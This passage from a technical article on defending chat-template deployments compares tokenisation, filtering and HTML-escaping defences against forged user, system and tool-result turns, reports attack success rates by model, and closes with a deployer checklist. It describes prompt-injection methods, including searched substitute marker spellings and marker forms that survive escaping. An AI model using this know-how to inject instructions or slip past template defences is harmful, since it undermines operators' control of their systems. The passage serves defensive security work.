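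On security alone, the filters sometimes do better than nameless tokenisation. Deletion reduced the success rate of a forged user turn to 74.6%, while nameless tokenisation left it at 92.8%. A filter removes the text that looks like a boundary, which nameless tokenisation keeps by design. Adding the warning narrows the difference to about one percentage point.

The right defence therefore depends on what the application does with text. A tool that classifies short customer reviews loses little by masking markers, but a coding assistant or a translator needs separate encoding because it has to reproduce its input exactly.

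The clearest evidence for nameless tokenisation comes from tool results, although the improvement is almost entirely in Qwen3.8-27B. Deletion left attack success on that model at 66.2%, the same as with no defence, perhaps because it turned the forged result into a plain instruction, which this model usually followed. Masking raised attack success on Ministral-3-8B from 0.0% to 76.7%. Yang and colleagues do not explain the increase, but it shows that a placeholder can change a model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend.

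### Why forged system turns became more successful

Every defence raised the forged system turn's average success rate, and nameless tokenisation raised it the most, from 46.9% to 68.0%. Results differed widely between models.

| Model | No defence | Nameless tokenisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.7% | 90.9% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | 71.3% |
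| gpt-oss-20b | 100.0% | 99.0% |

When the tokeniser encodes a forged boundary with reserved ids, the boundary moves the instruction out of the message the models have to answer, and three of the models usually ignored it. Safe encoding keeps the instruction inside that message, and those three models followed it more often.

Operators still have reason to remove the ids, because an attacker who knows the system can choose the forgery that works best, and with no defence the forged user turn succeeded almost every time. Yang and colleagues published the system-turn results only for prompts without the warning, so it is unknown how well that attack works when the warning is present.

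Safe encoding can interact with training in a similar way. Yang and colleagues tested a model that adds a role vector to every token. On this model, nameless tokenisation lowered the success rate of a forged user turn from 26.0% to 2.0%, but raised that of a forged system turn from 20.6% to 63.2%. In another trained model, which represents instructions and data differently, neither attack succeeded more than 0.3% of the time with either encoding. That model was 11.4 points less accurate on harmless tasks than the version without such training. Operators who combine defences should therefore test them together, because the benefits may not add up.

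### Keeping template and content apart in practice

Separate encoding requires the software to track which characters came from the template. The template engine in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running downloadable models, can do this by attaching a flag to every string that comes from user input. It keeps the flag when the template changes the string, for instance by lowercasing it. The engine outputs the prompt as a list of pieces with their flags, so the tokeniser can convert markers only in the pieces that came from the template.

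The flags break any template that builds a marker from user input, for example by putting the role name from a request between two brackets, because part of the marker then counts as untrusted. They also affect templates that add a space before each message so that the tokeniser can merge it with the first word. With marked input, the space belongs to the template and becomes a separate token.

When a template joins a list of strings, the result counts as user input only if every part does. This rule needs attention in a security review because a template that joins its own text with a user's could produce a string that the tokeniser treats as trusted.

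The feature works only if the program turns it on and passes the pieces to the tokeniser. In a Debian copy of llama.cpp's *server-common.cpp*, the code for chat requests stores the finished prompt as a single string, which appears to lose the flags. An operator should therefore test the version in use rather than rely on the feature's description.

Encoding pieces separately can also add characters. Mistral AI documents that its older tokenisers, which use SentencePiece, add a space at each encoding step, while the newer Tekken version does not. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, encoding the untrusted part separately made prompts at most one token longer on Qwen3-8B and never longer on Llama-3.1-8B, over 120 cases for each model.

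Zhan and colleagues also measured the defence's effect on harmless agent tasks. Their encoder changed no tokens in 545 tool outputs from AgentDojo or in 17 from InjecAgent. On 57 AgentDojo tasks without an injected instruction, agents completed 69.0% with the defence and 64.9% without it. The difference was not statistically significant. The test could reliably detect only a change of about 13.6 points, so it rules out a large drop in task completion but not a small one.

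### An attacker who searches for substitutes

Safe encoding also has to withstand the substitute spellings that Zhan and colleagues searched for. They chose each model's spelling on 110 practice cases and tested it on 400 new ones, alongside the six fixed respellings.

The table shows how many percentage points safe encoding takes off the attacker's best success rate in direct-harm cases.

| Model | Against six fixed respellings | Against the searched spelling |
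|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.8 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.2 | 5.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 45.7 | 1.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 51.8 | 12.2 |

The searched spellings came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended attack. A test with fixed attacks would have made the defence look far stronger, especially on GLM-4.5. The chosen spellings also kept their success rates on the new cases, so their success on the practice cases was probably not luck.

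The encoder worked correctly throughout, since none of the substitutes contained a reserved id. A filter can't easily block the substitutes either, because some are tokens that also occur in harmless text.

The attacker's search takes up to 14,630 model runs (133 candidates tested on 110 practice cases), and the result is specific to one model. Someone who copies markers from a public template doesn't do this work. But anyone can run a downloadable model privately, so the operator would see only the finished attack. Safe encoding therefore protects well against copied attacks but poorly against an attacker who prepares for a particular model.

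### Why HTML escaping protects some markers

Some applications build prompts with a general template language instead of the model's chat template. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, for example, uses Handlebars, which was originally made for web pages. Handlebars applies HTML escaping to text inserted with double braces, replacing certain characters with codes so that a browser won't treat a visitor's text as part of the page. Triple braces insert the text unchanged.

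*Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) examines how HTML escaping affects forged role markers. Escaping replaces angle brackets, ampersands, quotation marks and equals signs, but leaves square brackets, colons and hash signs unchanged. A marker therefore survives if it uses only characters that are harmless in HTML.

The table shows how many marker types in each family survive, and how often an attack made GPT-4o mini abandon its task and print the attacker's code. ChatML, which Qwen also uses, is the format with ‹|im_start|›.

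| Marker family | Characters | Types that survive | Success without escaping | Success with escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | angle brackets | 0 of 3 | 56% | 12% |
| XML tags | angle brackets | 0 of 4 | 94% | 75% |
| ChatML | angle brackets | 0 of 2 | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 2 | angle and square brackets | 2 of 6 | 33% | 0% |
| Markdown headings | hash signs | 2 of 2 | 88% | 88% |
| Role name and colon | letters and a colon | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% |
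| No markers | – | – | 88% | 90% |

Escaping lowered success only for families whose markers it changes. Each percentage comes from 48 trials (16 scenarios, each run three times), so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The survival counts are exact because they depend only on the characters.

Across all 5,760 trials, the choice of model mattered more than escaping. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed an attack. GPT-4.1 mini abandoned its task in 96% of trials without escaping and 94% with it, since it followed most injections with or without markers. These are inexpensive models from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

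The trials sent each prompt through a chat API, where the markers arrived as ordinary text. Rashidi expects escaping to matter more on a server that converts typed markers into reserved ids. This is plausible but uncertain, because in Yang and colleagues' study, reserved ids made a forged system turn less successful on three of the five models.

Rashidi recommends leaving escaping on and calls it "free and harmless", which seems too generous for prompts that contain code. Escaping changes every comparison sign and quotation mark in a program, and the study did not measure how this affects the answers. An operator who needs exact text should instead use separate encoding, which works for every marker with a reserved id, whatever characters it contains.

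### A checklist for deployers

1. **Encode template and content separately.** Insert the template's markers as ids, and encode user messages, files and tool results with an encoder that cannot produce reserved ids. Check every added token, including tool and reasoning markers. If separate encoding isn't possible, reject or mask markers instead of deleting them in a single pass.
2. **Restrict direct access to token ids.** llama.cpp's server code, for example, accepts prompts as lists of ids, which bypass any protection in the text encoder. Only trusted programs should be able to send them.
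3. **Review the stopping rules.** List every end token the model uses. Avoid marker strings as stop strings where users may want to quote them, and check what the server adds by itself, since llama.cpp combines stop strings from the request with others from the template. Programs that act on an answer should also require a closing field.
4. **Compare placeholders with attachments.** Before processing images, audio or video, count the placeholders in the prompt and reject the request if the number doesn't match the files. This applies to text placeholders as well as reserved ids.
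5. **Log the token ids.** Record them with the source of each part of the prompt and the reason generation stopped. A reserved id inside untrusted content then reveals an encoding fault that a text log would hide.
6. **Test with text that contains markers.** After every change to the model, tokeniser or template, ask the system to copy, count and summarise such text in both user messages and tool results. Include accents, emoji and leading spaces, and confirm that ordinary messages still produce the same ids as before.
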